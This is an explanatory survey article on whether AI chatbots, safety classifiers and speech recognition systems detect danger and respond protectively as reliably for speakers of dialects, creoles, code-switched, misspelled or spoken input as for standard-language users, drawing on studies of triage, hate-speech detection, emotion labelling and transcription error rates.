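# Do AI Models Protect Speakers of Non-Standard Language Varieties Equally Well?

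## What a protective behaviour is and how it can fail unequally

A protective behaviour is an action that an AI system takes for the safety of its user or a third person. For example, a chatbot may detect signs of suicidal thinking and give the number of a crisis line, or an automated health line may tell a caller to go to hospital now. People describe emergencies to these systems in dialect, in a mixture of two languages, in hurried and misspelled text, or aloud through transcription software. It is still unclear whether the systems detect danger equally often in all these forms. Researchers have seldom tested this directly, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as medical triage, hate-speech detection and speech transcription.

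### Protection and refusal

A protective behaviour is a response to a sign that someone is in danger. It differs from refusing a harmful request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, because the message that contains the sign often requests nothing harmful. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, describe a child who asks for help with homework about volcanoes and lets slip that her arm has been sore since the evening before, and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper whenever she gets something wrong. A model could explain magma correctly and break none of its rules, yet do nothing about the danger she may be in.

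Egal and Taskin wrote five disclosures by imaginary children and sent each to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, and all six chatbots recognised the harm and refused. Another disclosure was placed inside a homework request, which gave the chatbots nothing to refuse, and no reply to it showed comparable recognition. None of the thirty replies asked the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend after a partial disclosure. The test was small, and the two scorers at first disagreed on six replies, but the pattern fits Egal and Taskin's audit of 17 safety taxonomies, which found no category for a user who discloses harm done by someone else. According to *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), child-safety benchmarks have also traditionally concentrated on requests openly tied to a category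 of harm, and only recent ones include innocent-looking requests whose safety depends on who is asking.

A single reply can also both refuse and protect. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who writes "I want to shoot someone" and asks for nothing. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) marked a bare "I can't help with that" as a flawed answer and preferred one that suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. A new edition, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, has since replaced it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions similar in practice, though he was judging the whole document rather than this example. Other developers take a similar view. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open language model,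 lists among its failures giving no warning when a user talks of self-harm and not directing the user to professional help. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), written by a group that includes Microsoft employees and suicide-prevention trainers, argues that a chatbot which avoids liability by refusing to engage with people in crisis misses a chance to help them.

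### Four kinds of protective behaviour

Crisis detection means recognising that a person may be close to serious harm, whether or not they say so. In another Model Spec example, a user has lost a job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the reply to express concern for the user's safety and point to a crisis helpline. A reply that offers sympathy and then directions to a hardware store counts as a violation.

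A harm warning tells someone about a danger they have not noticed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they plan to drive around the clock. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT might interpret this as play, and wanted it to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest.

Advising someone to seek urgent care is a protective behaviour in medicine. Suppose someone asks which antacid works fastest and adds that the pain runs down their left arm. The useful reply tells them to go to an emergency department instead of recommending an antacid.

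Escalation passes the case to a human, a crisis line or an emergency service. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may alert the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, if the family has linked its accounts, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 such police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline. Without one, the count doesn't show how many dangerous cases the company missed, or in which languages.

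### Five kinds of input

A non-standard variety is a form of a language other than the one schools teach and formal writing uses. The term does not imply a defect. Dialects are the most familiar kind. African American English, for example, has its own regular grammar, which a system trained mostly on other varieties of English may misread.

Many people also switch between languages within a conversation or sentence, which linguists call code-switching, or type a language in an alphabet other than its usual one. Romanised text, such as Hindi in Latin letters or the Latin-letter Arabic called Arabizi, is an example. Safety tests rarely cover this kind of writing. Arabic benchmarks cover regional dialects, but Egal and Taskin found none that tests whether a model recognises a report of being hurt from a child who writes in dialect, mixes Arabic with English or types in Arabizi.

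Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, can introduce strange wording that the speaker did not use. A system that reads only the transcript cannot reliably tell whether such wording came from the software or the speaker.

A further category is misspelled or informal text, which people of any background produce when they are tired, young, upset or typing with one thumb. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), researchers sent four chatbots the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl in a suicidal crisis, which began "idk why im here" and misspelled the word "everything". Some replies gave crisis-line numbers, while another moved on to suggesting distractions and gave none. The comparison shows how much chatbots differ from one another, but not how the spelling affected their replies, because all four received the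 same text.

The last kind is text by people with limited literacy or a limited command of the language. It may contain no misspellings. A mother who does not know the English word "seizure" might write that her son is shaking and will not wake up, and a system must recognise the emergency from that description.

These five features often overlap in one person. For example, a woman who grew up with Moroccan Arabic and French and had four years of school might type to her sister in a mixture of both, in Latin letters, spelling by ear. When the matter is serious she would rather speak, so a system would also have to rely on ASR to understand her. A system could pass a separate test on each feature and still fail her, since the difficulties may compound.

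### From the message to the help

Between a person's words and any help lie four steps.

1. If the person speaks, ASR transcribes the speech. Written messages skip this step.
2. The chatbot itself, or a separate classifier running beside it, recognises that the text reports danger.
3. The system decides to act: to warn, to refer, to alert a human, or to carry on as before.
4. The user receives help in a form that he or she can understand and use.

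A failure at any step can leave the caller unprotected. The software may transcribe "chest pain" as "just pain", so that every later step works from the wrong words. If the transcript is right, the classifier may still fail to connect the caller's phrase with the heart, or may connect them too weakly for the system to act. If the system does act, it may reply with a paragraph of formal English that the caller cannot follow. These four failures look the same to the caller but have little in common for whoever has to repair the system, which is the main reason for treating the steps separately.

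Real systems involve more stages and more people than this outline suggests. OpenAI says that automated tools flag conversations, trained staff then read them in context, and a smaller number are investigated further before anyone contacts the police. A reviewer who does not know the user's dialect can therefore wrongly dismiss a conversation that the software correctly flagged. Published results seldom separate the stages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests. That figure combines recognition and response, and it is not broken down by language.

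### Counting the people a system misses

In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each send a system 1,000 messages, all from different people. In each group, 50 messages report real danger and 950 do not. The system can fail by overlooking a person in danger, which is a miss, or by treating a safe person as endangered, which is a false alarm.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger | 50 | 50 |
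| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 45 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 4.7% | 3.2% |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the system judges correctly. It is the same for both groups here, because each has 50 errors in 1,000. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of people in danger whom the system recognises as such. The system recognises 45 of 50 in group A and 30 of 50 in group B. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of people *not* in danger whom the system treats as if they were, so its denominator is 950. The system misses four times as many people in group B as in group A (20 versus 5), but the accuracy figure does not reflect this difference.

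The reason is arithmetic. If *p* is the share of messages that report danger, then

accuracy = 1 − [*p* × miss rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate].

With *p* at 5%, a one-point change in the false alarm rate changes accuracy nineteen times as much as a one-point change in the miss rate. A system that ignored every message would also score 95% here. For a general chatbot, 5% is a high estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations about suicide and self-harm as so rare that detecting them remains a research problem. If one message in a thousand reports danger, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

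Something close to this has happened in a real test. In *MHDash*, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate the level of risk in 150 simulated mental-health dialogues. Two small models the team had trained for the task were the most accurate, at 68%, but recognised none of the severe cases. GPT-4o recognised every severe case, although it was right only 27% of the time overall. These results are limited evidence because the reported percentages fit a total of about eight severe cases, the models are old by now, and a severe case rated "moderate" counts as missed even though that rating might still have brought help. The test also tells us little about non-standard language, because the team had removed source posts with unusual readability scores and GPT-4o wrote the dialogues.

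Most detectors give each message a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Group B has fewer false alarms and more misses than group A, as one would expect if both groups had the same threshold but B's messages, dangerous and harmless alike, scored lower. The detector may also be bad at telling B's dangerous messages from B's harmless ones, in which case no threshold would fix the problem. The counts in the table are not enough to show which explanation is correct.

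*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports both problems in tests of five open systems on hate-speech test sentences in eleven languages. One classifier gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would pass a typical harmless sentence in French but flag one in Portuguese. Another system, a guard model (a separate model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe), missed 77% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi against 9% in English, and was barely better than chance at ranking hateful Hindi sentences above harmless ones. It also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in English, 20% against 26%, so a check for false positives alone would have suggested that it served Hindi speakers better. All three researchers disclose that they hold positions at a company that develops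 detection software. The study tested detection of hate speech rather than calls for help, so it is evidence of how detectors err but not of how often they miss a crisis.

Unequal performance is a difference between groups in overall accuracy or answer quality, while unequal protection is a difference in the chance that a person in danger receives the help the system ought to give. Groups A and B have equal accuracy but unequal protection. Protection can also be equal when accuracy differs. A group C with 5 misses and 95 false alarms would have an accuracy of only 90%, but its members in danger would be as likely to be recognised as those in group A.

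Group C would still have a grievance. Sabadin and colleagues distinguish speakers whom a system fails to protect from speakers whom it silences by mistaking their ordinary speech for harm, and they expect both problems to affect largely the same communities. In a crisis setting, a false alarm can lead to an unwanted hotline message or a police visit. Egal and Taskin point out that children complain about their parents all the time, so a very sensitive detector would send thousands of ordinary complaints to child-protection systems that already receive too many referrals. They add that alerting a parent is a poor remedy when the parent may be the source of the harm.

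Recall is also an incomplete measure of protection, because it covers only recognition, and a person's chance of help depends on all four steps. Unless a system shows a crisis number to everyone, recall limits how many people it can help. If recall for a group is 60%, the system can help at most 60% of the group's endangered members, and fewer if some of its replies are useless to the people who get them.

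## How speech recognition errors hide signs of danger

When someone speaks to an AI system instead of typing, transcription is the first step where a sign of danger can be lost.

### How sound becomes words

A stretch of sound rarely fits only one sequence of words, so an ASR system has to choose. Older systems chose by combining separate models. If *A* is the audio and *W* a candidate sequence of words, they looked for the *W* with the highest value of

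P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*).

Here P(*A* | *W*) measures how well the sound fits the words, and P(*W*) measures how likely those words are in the language, whoever is speaking. Modern systems combine these two parts into one model that converts audio directly into words. They still predict the most probable sequence of words, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*.

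Both factors can work against a speaker of a non-standard variety. If the training recordings include few people with her accent, her vowels may fit the wrong word better than the right one. If her grammar is rare in the training data, the system may choose a standard phrase even though it matches the sound badly. Harrington and colleagues found both kinds of error in transcripts of young men from Bradford and Leicester. "I were like" became "I don't like", and "for long time" became "for a long time". The system also got unfamiliar names wrong, writing "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, and once "Brazil" for "Bradford".

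The added "a" does no harm, but the process that tidied the grammar there also produced a fluent phrase nobody had said, "I don't like".

### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually report the quality of ASR as word error rate (WER):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added and *N* the number of words the person spoke. Because added words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%.

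Suppose a caller says the five words "um he is not breathing". The word error rate (WER) is 20% whether the software drops "um" or "not", but without "not" the transcript reads "um he is breathing". Some researchers delete fillers such as "um" before scoring, but dropping "not" still counts the same as dropping "the".

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tests how well word error rate (WER) matches medical judgement. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with ASR transcripts that contained errors, and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER matched their ratings poorly. Automated measures that compare the meaning of two sentences also matched poorly, though some came closer. The clinicians at first agreed on only 79% of cases, mostly because they drew the line between no impact and minimal impact differently.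 Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, a company that runs automated calls to patients. The study does not report results by dialect.

A small rise in WER can also come with a large rise in dangerous errors. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo et al., 2026) added background noise to 272 simulated consultations in English and had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Mild office, cafeteria and traffic noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes that GPT-5.2 rated unsafe, from a baseline of 13.6%. In one example, pain that had been intense "for the last two hours" became pain "for the last two days", which sounds less urgent.

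Some of these errors raised false alarms instead of hiding danger. When the added noise was other people talking, even at the mildest level, 75% of the consultations gained a false warning sign, because the software picked up symptoms and drugs from the background voices. Only 2.2% had a drop in urgency rating that did not also occur with the clean recording. An unfamiliar accent adds no second speaker, so its errors may hide danger more often than they raise false alarms, but this experiment tested only noise. It shows that transcription can cause both false alarms and misses, and that WER does not detect either.

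A low average error rate does not guarantee that a speech-to-text model transcribed the medically important words correctly. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested twelve models on emergency medical conversations and found that error rates for whole conversations did not always reflect error rates for the symptoms mentioned in them.

### Which speakers get more errors

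The best-known audit is now dated, but later work still builds on its design. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 19.8 hours of audio. The average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers, and every system had a similar gap.

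The average error rates understate the gap between Black and White speakers. For 23% of the Black speakers' recordings, the transcript had more than half its words wrong and could be considered unusable, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers' recordings.

Koenecke and colleagues also tested whether grammar or pronunciation caused the gap. African American English allows a speaker to leave out "is", as in "he a pastor", and the language model GPT-2 assigned that phrase a much lower probability than "he's a pastor". But when Black and White speakers said exactly the same short phrases, the systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers, which suggests that pronunciation and rhythm are the main cause. Region may also explain part of the gap, since the White speakers came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States. However, error rates rose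 with the number of dialect features a speaker used, and the rates for Black speakers in Rochester, who used the fewest, were close to those for White speakers in California.

Not every study finds a difference. Seyedi, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services*, transcribed 65 psychiatric interviews. The best software had a median WER of 8.9%, close to the 7.6% of a paid human service, and no service did significantly worse for participants who were not White. This is weak evidence of equality because only 26 participants were not White, they came from several backgrounds, and the whole sample averaged 17 years of education. The study also did not measure dialect, and race is a poor substitute for it.

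Harrington and colleagues studied thirteen men with non-standard British accents, some of whom had grown up in Punjabi-speaking families. Each man contributed about five minutes of relaxed conversation, recorded in a quiet room with a good microphone. The team transcribed the recordings with CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's open Whisper model, and about 10% of the content of the transcripts was wrong. The best systems on a public leaderboard average about 4.4% errors, but on different recordings. The study also had no comparison group with a standard accent, so we can't tell from it how many errors the accents caused.

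Of the substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning, or roughly eleven changed meanings per minute of speech. The test was strict, since even "I didn't know that" turned into "I don't know that" counted as a loss. Substitutions that changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original are more worrying for safety, because a reviewer has little reason to question them. These made up 26.5% of the total. In one, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

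The researchers could not make out 69 stretches of speech even after repeated listening. The software wrote words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking the omission. A visible gap would at least prompt a chatbot or a dispatcher to ask the caller to repeat something.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), by Haq, Rudovic and colleagues at the bank NatWest, also measured what an assistant did with the faulty transcripts. The researchers had 90 people with Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British accents record questions about their spending, then added noise, echo and telephone distortion. When the model Qwen3-ASR processed the audio in one-second pieces, its WER was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. When it processed the whole recording before transcribing, WER ranged from 10.2% to 11.8% across the four groups, and the Scottish group no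 longer had the highest. The disadvantage therefore came from processing audio in short pieces, which lets an assistant reply quickly, and a developer who tested only the slower version would not have seen it.

Across all the models, a lower WER went with more correct answers (a correlation of −0.93), but which words the systems got right mattered more than the total number of errors. They wrote the name of a common shop correctly only 56.3% of the time, and sometimes turned "sixty" into "sixteen" or "six". Haq and colleagues note that when a request is garbled, the assistant stalls and the customer can try again, whereas a plausible wrong number produces a confident wrong answer. Such an error might lose a bank customer money, and it could be fatal when someone is reporting how many tablets she has swallowed.

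Creole languages can fare much worse. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, found a WER of 89% for Whisper Large on Jamaican Patois. After training on 40 hours of transcribed Patois, the smaller Whisper Medium reached 30%. Because the two figures come from different models, they don't measure the effect of training alone. The recordings were also songs with instrumental backing, so the results are weak evidence of the error rate on a telephone call. Still, the lower error rate after training suggests that much of the failure came from a lack of suitable training data rather than from anything unrecognisable about Patois.

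### Recent systems

Current software makes fewer errors overall, but the gap between standard and dialect speech persists. *Sada-ASR* (2026) tested twelve systems on nine varieties of Arabic, and was run by the developers of one of those systems. It reports that the system with the lowest overall error rate had an average WER across eight dialects 3.0 times its WER for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that schools teach. For the second-best system, the ratio was 2.6. The results imply that the developers' own system had a WER of about 6% on Modern Standard Arabic and 17% on dialect.

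*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports word error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% on conversational African American English, but the five systems tested were small or older ones that a large company would be unlikely to use today.

Many newer systems use a large language model to write out the words. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models and found that the language models did not amplify racial bias, even though a model that relies more on predicting likely text could replace more of what a dialect speaker says. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper added words that were not spoken at a rate of 9.62%, while every system built on a large language model stayed below 3.1%.

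Some models process audio directly instead of a transcript. This is appealing because sound carries information that a transcript loses, such as emotion and emphasis, as *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) explains. A frightened voice might then alert the model even if it misheard a word. It is unclear whether this works equally well for all accents, but models do not yet understand all accents equally well. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and a second closed model answered about 94% of spoken comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent. With a Mandarin accent, accuracy fell to between 88% and 90%, so the models made nearly twice as many errors. The voices were synthetic, and real speakers vary more.

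Noise can widen a gap that is barely visible in quiet conditions. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, had word error rates between 7% and 10% for American, Indian and British accents in quiet. With loud chatter in the background, the rate rose to about 25% for American speakers and to between 34% and 43% for Indian and British speakers. However, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that severe distortion usually narrowed the gaps, because recognition failed for everyone. A small gap in a very noisy test therefore doesn't show that a model recognizes any group's speech well.

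Ashungafac, Sanni and Awobade (2025) found in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* that models which accept both text and audio handled African accents better than conventional speech recognition systems but struggled with specialised names. In an emergency, the most important information for a responder may be the name of a drug or a village.

### Speech about harm

All these studies measured transcription, comprehension or routine requests. There is less evidence on how ASR handles talk of danger, and most of it is not broken down by dialect.

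Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, ran Google's speech service on 100 therapy sessions at American colleges. The word error rate (WER) was 25% overall and averaged 34% for the 97 sentences that clinicians marked as being about harm to oneself or others. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and the median harm-related sentence had a WER of only 16%. The service also preserved the meaning of harm-related sentences better than that of the rest, according to a computed measure.

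Such averages are little help to someone whose sentence was transcribed wrongly. The software transcribed one therapist's question about plans to "hurt yourself" as "dirt yourself". Patients said "dead", "death", "depression", "died" or "suicide" 103 times, and the software missed 17 of them. The software is six years old, the patients were mostly young women, and the study did not compare dialects. The study gives a reason to measure errors in harm-related speech separately, but it does not provide a current error rate.

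The nearest thing to a test of protection on dialect speech comes from a Levantine Arabic helpline. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes a system that transcribes calls and then classifies the risk of suicide, apparently the first for such calls in that variety. Its performance varied substantially with the language model and the definition of risk. The study did not compare dialect callers with callers who spoke Standard Arabic, so it does not show whether the system protects both groups equally well.

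People in danger may also speak in ways that ordinary tests leave out, such as whispering while hiding from a violent partner. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that the dictation systems of Zoom and OpenAI's GPT-Live had almost the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, GPT-Live's WER rose only to 8.8%, while Zoom's rose to 34.7%, nearly all of it from missing words. The sample was small, so the true difference between the two systems could be anywhere from 10 to 52 percentage points.

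A cry for help may also be very short. In recordings of Black and White patients with home-care nurses, *Decoding disparities* found that one Amazon service had a word error rate of 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. Most of the difference arose because the software attributed words to the wrong speaker, so a patient's "I can't breathe" might be transcribed as the nurse's words.

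### The chance that the important words survive

A simple calculation connects WER to a missed emergency. Suppose a caller says "the baby is not breathing", and the system can recognise the danger only if "baby", "not" and "breathing" all reach the transcript. If every word is equally likely to be lost and errors are independent of each other, the chance that all three survive is about

(1 − WER)³.

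That gives 87% at the leaderboard's WER of 4.4%, 73% at the 10% found for the thirteen British speakers, and 29% at the 34% found for harm-related sentences in therapy. A modest-looking difference in WER can thus mean a large difference in how many emergencies are transcribed intact.

The result can be too pessimistic. If the transcript reads "the baby is not breeding", a good language model will probably infer what the caller meant. Callers also repeat themselves and mention other symptoms. Some errors are added words, which raise WER without removing anything. In one case reported by Haq and colleagues, a system had a WER of 49.8% with other people talking in the background. At that rate, the formula predicts that three given words would all be transcribed correctly only 13% of the time. Yet the assistant filled in all five parts of the request correctly in 67% of cases, because most of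 the errors were added words and the financial terms were transcribed correctly.

Uneven errors across sentences have a similar effect on the average. If half of all sentences are transcribed perfectly and the other half have a WER of 68%, the mean WER is still 34%, but all three words are transcribed correctly in about 52% of sentences instead of 29%. The therapy results showed a somewhat similar pattern, with a median WER far below the mean and rates for individual sentences ranging from 0% to 100%. People whose speech falls in the bad half don't benefit from the better average.

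The calculation is too optimistic when errors are concentrated in the words that matter. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) found that Whisper correctly transcribed 86% of the words that German dialects share with Standard German but got 63% of dialect-specific word choices wrong. By the same formula, three shared words would all be transcribed correctly 64% of the time, and three dialect words only about 5%. An otherwise good transcript could therefore miss a caller's dialect words for "faint" or "swollen". Context would also help less, because a language model may handle the dialect word no better than the speech recogniser did.

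The balance between these effects depends on the caller, the emergency and the software, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from WER alone. The formula is most useful for showing how quickly small losses add up.

### Does stress make recognition worse?

Nearly all the recordings in these studies come from calm people. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for software to support emergency dispatchers in the Caribbean, argues that calm recordings hide the worst failures. It hypothesises that stress moves speakers towards the variety they grew up with, and that ASR therefore performs worst when callers most need it.

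The argument is based on research into people who speak more than one language or variety. According to the inhibitory control model, the variety a speaker is not using stays active in the mind, and suppressing it takes effort. Stress reduces the capacity for that effort, so the suppressed variety is more likely to appear in their speech.

In Jamaica, speech ranges from the most creole forms (the basilect) to Standard English (the acrolect), and most people usually speak somewhere in between. A woman who uses Standard English at work might shift towards Patois when her house is flooding. *TRIDENT* gives the example "mi granmodda drop dung an she nah move", which means that the speaker's grandmother has collapsed and is not moving. A recogniser built for Standard English could easily write "now" for "nah", which would reverse the most important fact in the call by implying that she is moving.

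*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 people from four dialect communities in the United States. Participants described switching to a more standard variety and exaggerating their pronunciation so that voice systems would recognize their speech. If they can do this on an ordinary day but not in an emergency, everyday use will make a system seem safer than it is. The survey did not test this, since it asked only about regular use.

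The shift may not be so regular, because speakers also adapt to their listener. An emergency operator is a stranger with authority, and many people would speak to one more formally than usual. The sociolinguistic work that Galbraith and colleagues cite describes Jamaicans as able to shift in either direction. Worse recognition during emergencies would not prove the hypothesis, because fear also changes the voice. In one set of real emergency recordings that they cite, average pitch rose from 124 to 200 hertz. Higher pitch, background noise and breathlessness could all raise the error rate for a caller who had not changed variety.

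*TRIDENT* already builds on the hypothesis by prioritizing a call for human attention when the transcript is uncertain and the caller sounds distressed. But nobody has yet tested the idea on Caribbean emergency calls, and Galbraith and colleagues leave that to future work.

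## What dialect changes in written messages

A typed message needs no transcription, so the system receives the words the user chose. If it still misses a sign of danger, it has misunderstood those words or failed to act on them. Dialect can contribute to this because the model may have seen little text in the dialect or learned from examples that outsiders misread. It may also mistake sadness for anger or take a local expression of despair literally.

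Most of the research concerns African American English, and very little of it counts missed emergencies. It therefore explains how a system could miss danger described in a dialect better than it shows how often this happens.

### Little dialect in the training data

Language models learn from large collections of text that contain very little dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Developers' automated filters for low-quality or toxic text add to the shortage by removing a disproportionate amount of the dialect.

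In a collection of a billion documents, those shares would still come to between 70,000 and 1.8 million. That is probably enough for a large model to learn much of the dialect's grammar. But few of those documents will describe an overdose or a violent partner, so its training data may contain hardly any emergencies reported in the dialect.

Models seem to understand African American English less well than standard English. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to rewrite about 4,200 exam and logic questions in the dialect, then gave both versions to seven models. All seven were less accurate on the dialect versions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, for example, fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logical reasoning. The rewriting may have changed the meaning of some questions, since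 a check that converted them back into standard English found 93.7% equivalence in meaning. The models are also several generations old. Wrong answers to these questions put nobody in danger, so the results show unequal performance rather than unequal protection.

A small grammatical misunderstanding could matter in a crisis. In African American English, "he be working" means he works regularly, not that he is working right now. Someone who writes "I be thinking about not waking up" is reporting a thought that keeps coming back. A model that reads "be" as a mistake for "am" would understand the topic but miss that the thought recurs. Clinicians care about frequency. The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, scores each symptom by how often it occurs.

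### Annotators who do not speak the dialect

A safety classifier usually learns from examples labelled by people. If those people misread a dialect, the classifier learns their mistakes. Testing may not reveal these mistakes, because developers often get the test labels from the same kind of annotators. If those annotators misread the dialect in the same way, the test counts the classifier's mistakes as correct answers.

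Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that speakers and non-speakers of African American English read emotions in it differently. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for features of the dialect. Twelve people then labelled the emotions in 875 of the tweets, about half of them rich in dialect features. Three of the annotators were African Americans who speak the dialect, and the other nine did not speak it.

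The dialect speakers reported more of almost every emotion, whichever variety a tweet was written in. The exception was disgust, which the other annotators found more often in the dialect tweets. The two groups differed significantly on sadness, anger, fear and disgust, with the largest difference on sadness. Because there were only three dialect speakers, some of these differences may reflect individual temperament. Agreement among all twelve annotators was also low. But if people who don't speak the dialect tend to overlook sadness, their labels are a poor basis for a system meant to detect despair.

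Part of the disagreement comes from some annotators not knowing how dialect speakers talk to each other. "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to a White reader, but African Americans often say it in fun. Profanity also misled annotators who did not speak the dialect, influencing their labels and the models' predictions more than the labels of dialect speakers.

### Anger in place of sadness

Dorn and colleagues also compared emotion classifiers with the human labels. For the dialect tweets, they counted only the dialect speakers' judgement as correct. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, had a false alarm rate for anger of 25% on tweets with few or no dialect features and 60% on dialect tweets. GPT-4o mini had a lower average rate of 12%, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for dialect tweets as for the rest.

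The models also missed some emotions more often in dialect tweets. GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often, although its average miss rate for joy was only 9%. Missing sadness matters more for safety. SpanEmo missed it 3.1 times as often, and the other three leading models in the test missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often.

Almost none of this shows up in average recall. Averaged across emotions, each model's recall on the dialect tweets was within three percentage points of its recall on the whole sample. One likely reason is that a model that tends to label dialect tweets as angry also catches more of the tweets that really are angry, which offsets its lower recall on joy and sadness. The comparison also understates the gap between dialect and other tweets, because dialect tweets make up nearly half of the whole sample.

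Only dialect speakers judged the dialect tweets, and they reported more emotion in general. This gave the models more emotions to miss, which may have inflated the miss rates for joy and sadness. It cannot easily explain the false alarms for anger, because annotators who see more anger leave fewer tweets in which a prediction of anger is wrong, so the finding about anger is more secure.

A system may respond to the wrong emotion when someone is in danger. If a man writes in despair and the system detects only anger, it may try to calm him down or object to his language instead of asking whether he is safe. Dorn and colleagues did not test for this. The tweets they studied were not reports of crises, and each could carry several emotions, so a model that wrongly detected anger may still have detected the sadness.

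### How one detector can both over-flag and miss danger

Research on dialect and safety software began with a different error, in which a detector treats ordinary speech as abuse. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that annotators of widely used hate-speech datasets had rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive, and that classifiers trained on these datasets did the same. Their work explains how this error arises, but it did not involve people in crisis, so it does not measure how many of them a detector would miss.

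A detector that flags a dialect too readily can also miss real danger in it. This would be unlikely if the detector simply gave every message in the dialect a higher score, but it can also react to the wrong features of a message. Suppose it scores messages from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. A joke between friends scores 0.6 because it contains swear words that mostly appeared in abusive messages during training. A quiet statement of despair in the same dialect scores 0.4 because the detector fails to recognize the idiom, so only the joke is flagged. Changing the threshold can't correct both errors, because the joke scores higher than the statement of despair. A threshold of 0.3 would flag both messages, along with many others, and a threshold of 0.7 would flag neither.

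Many moderation systems score harms such as harassment and self-harm separately. Because these scores depend on different words, a system can over-flag a dialect for harassment and under-detect self-harm in it. A user in crisis who swears might get only a warning about abusive language. A system can also miss more harm in a language without over-flagging it, as Sabadin and colleagues found for a guard model in Hindi.

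### Distress that sounds indirect to an outsider

People in despair often avoid saying that they want to die, and each community has its own ways of hinting at it. Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with a largely English vocabulary, may say "my head dey heavy" or "i no get ginger for body". According to *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026), such phrases can express fatigue, low mood or a loss of pleasure. An outsider might think the first phrase describes a headache, so whether an expression is indirect depends partly on who is listening.

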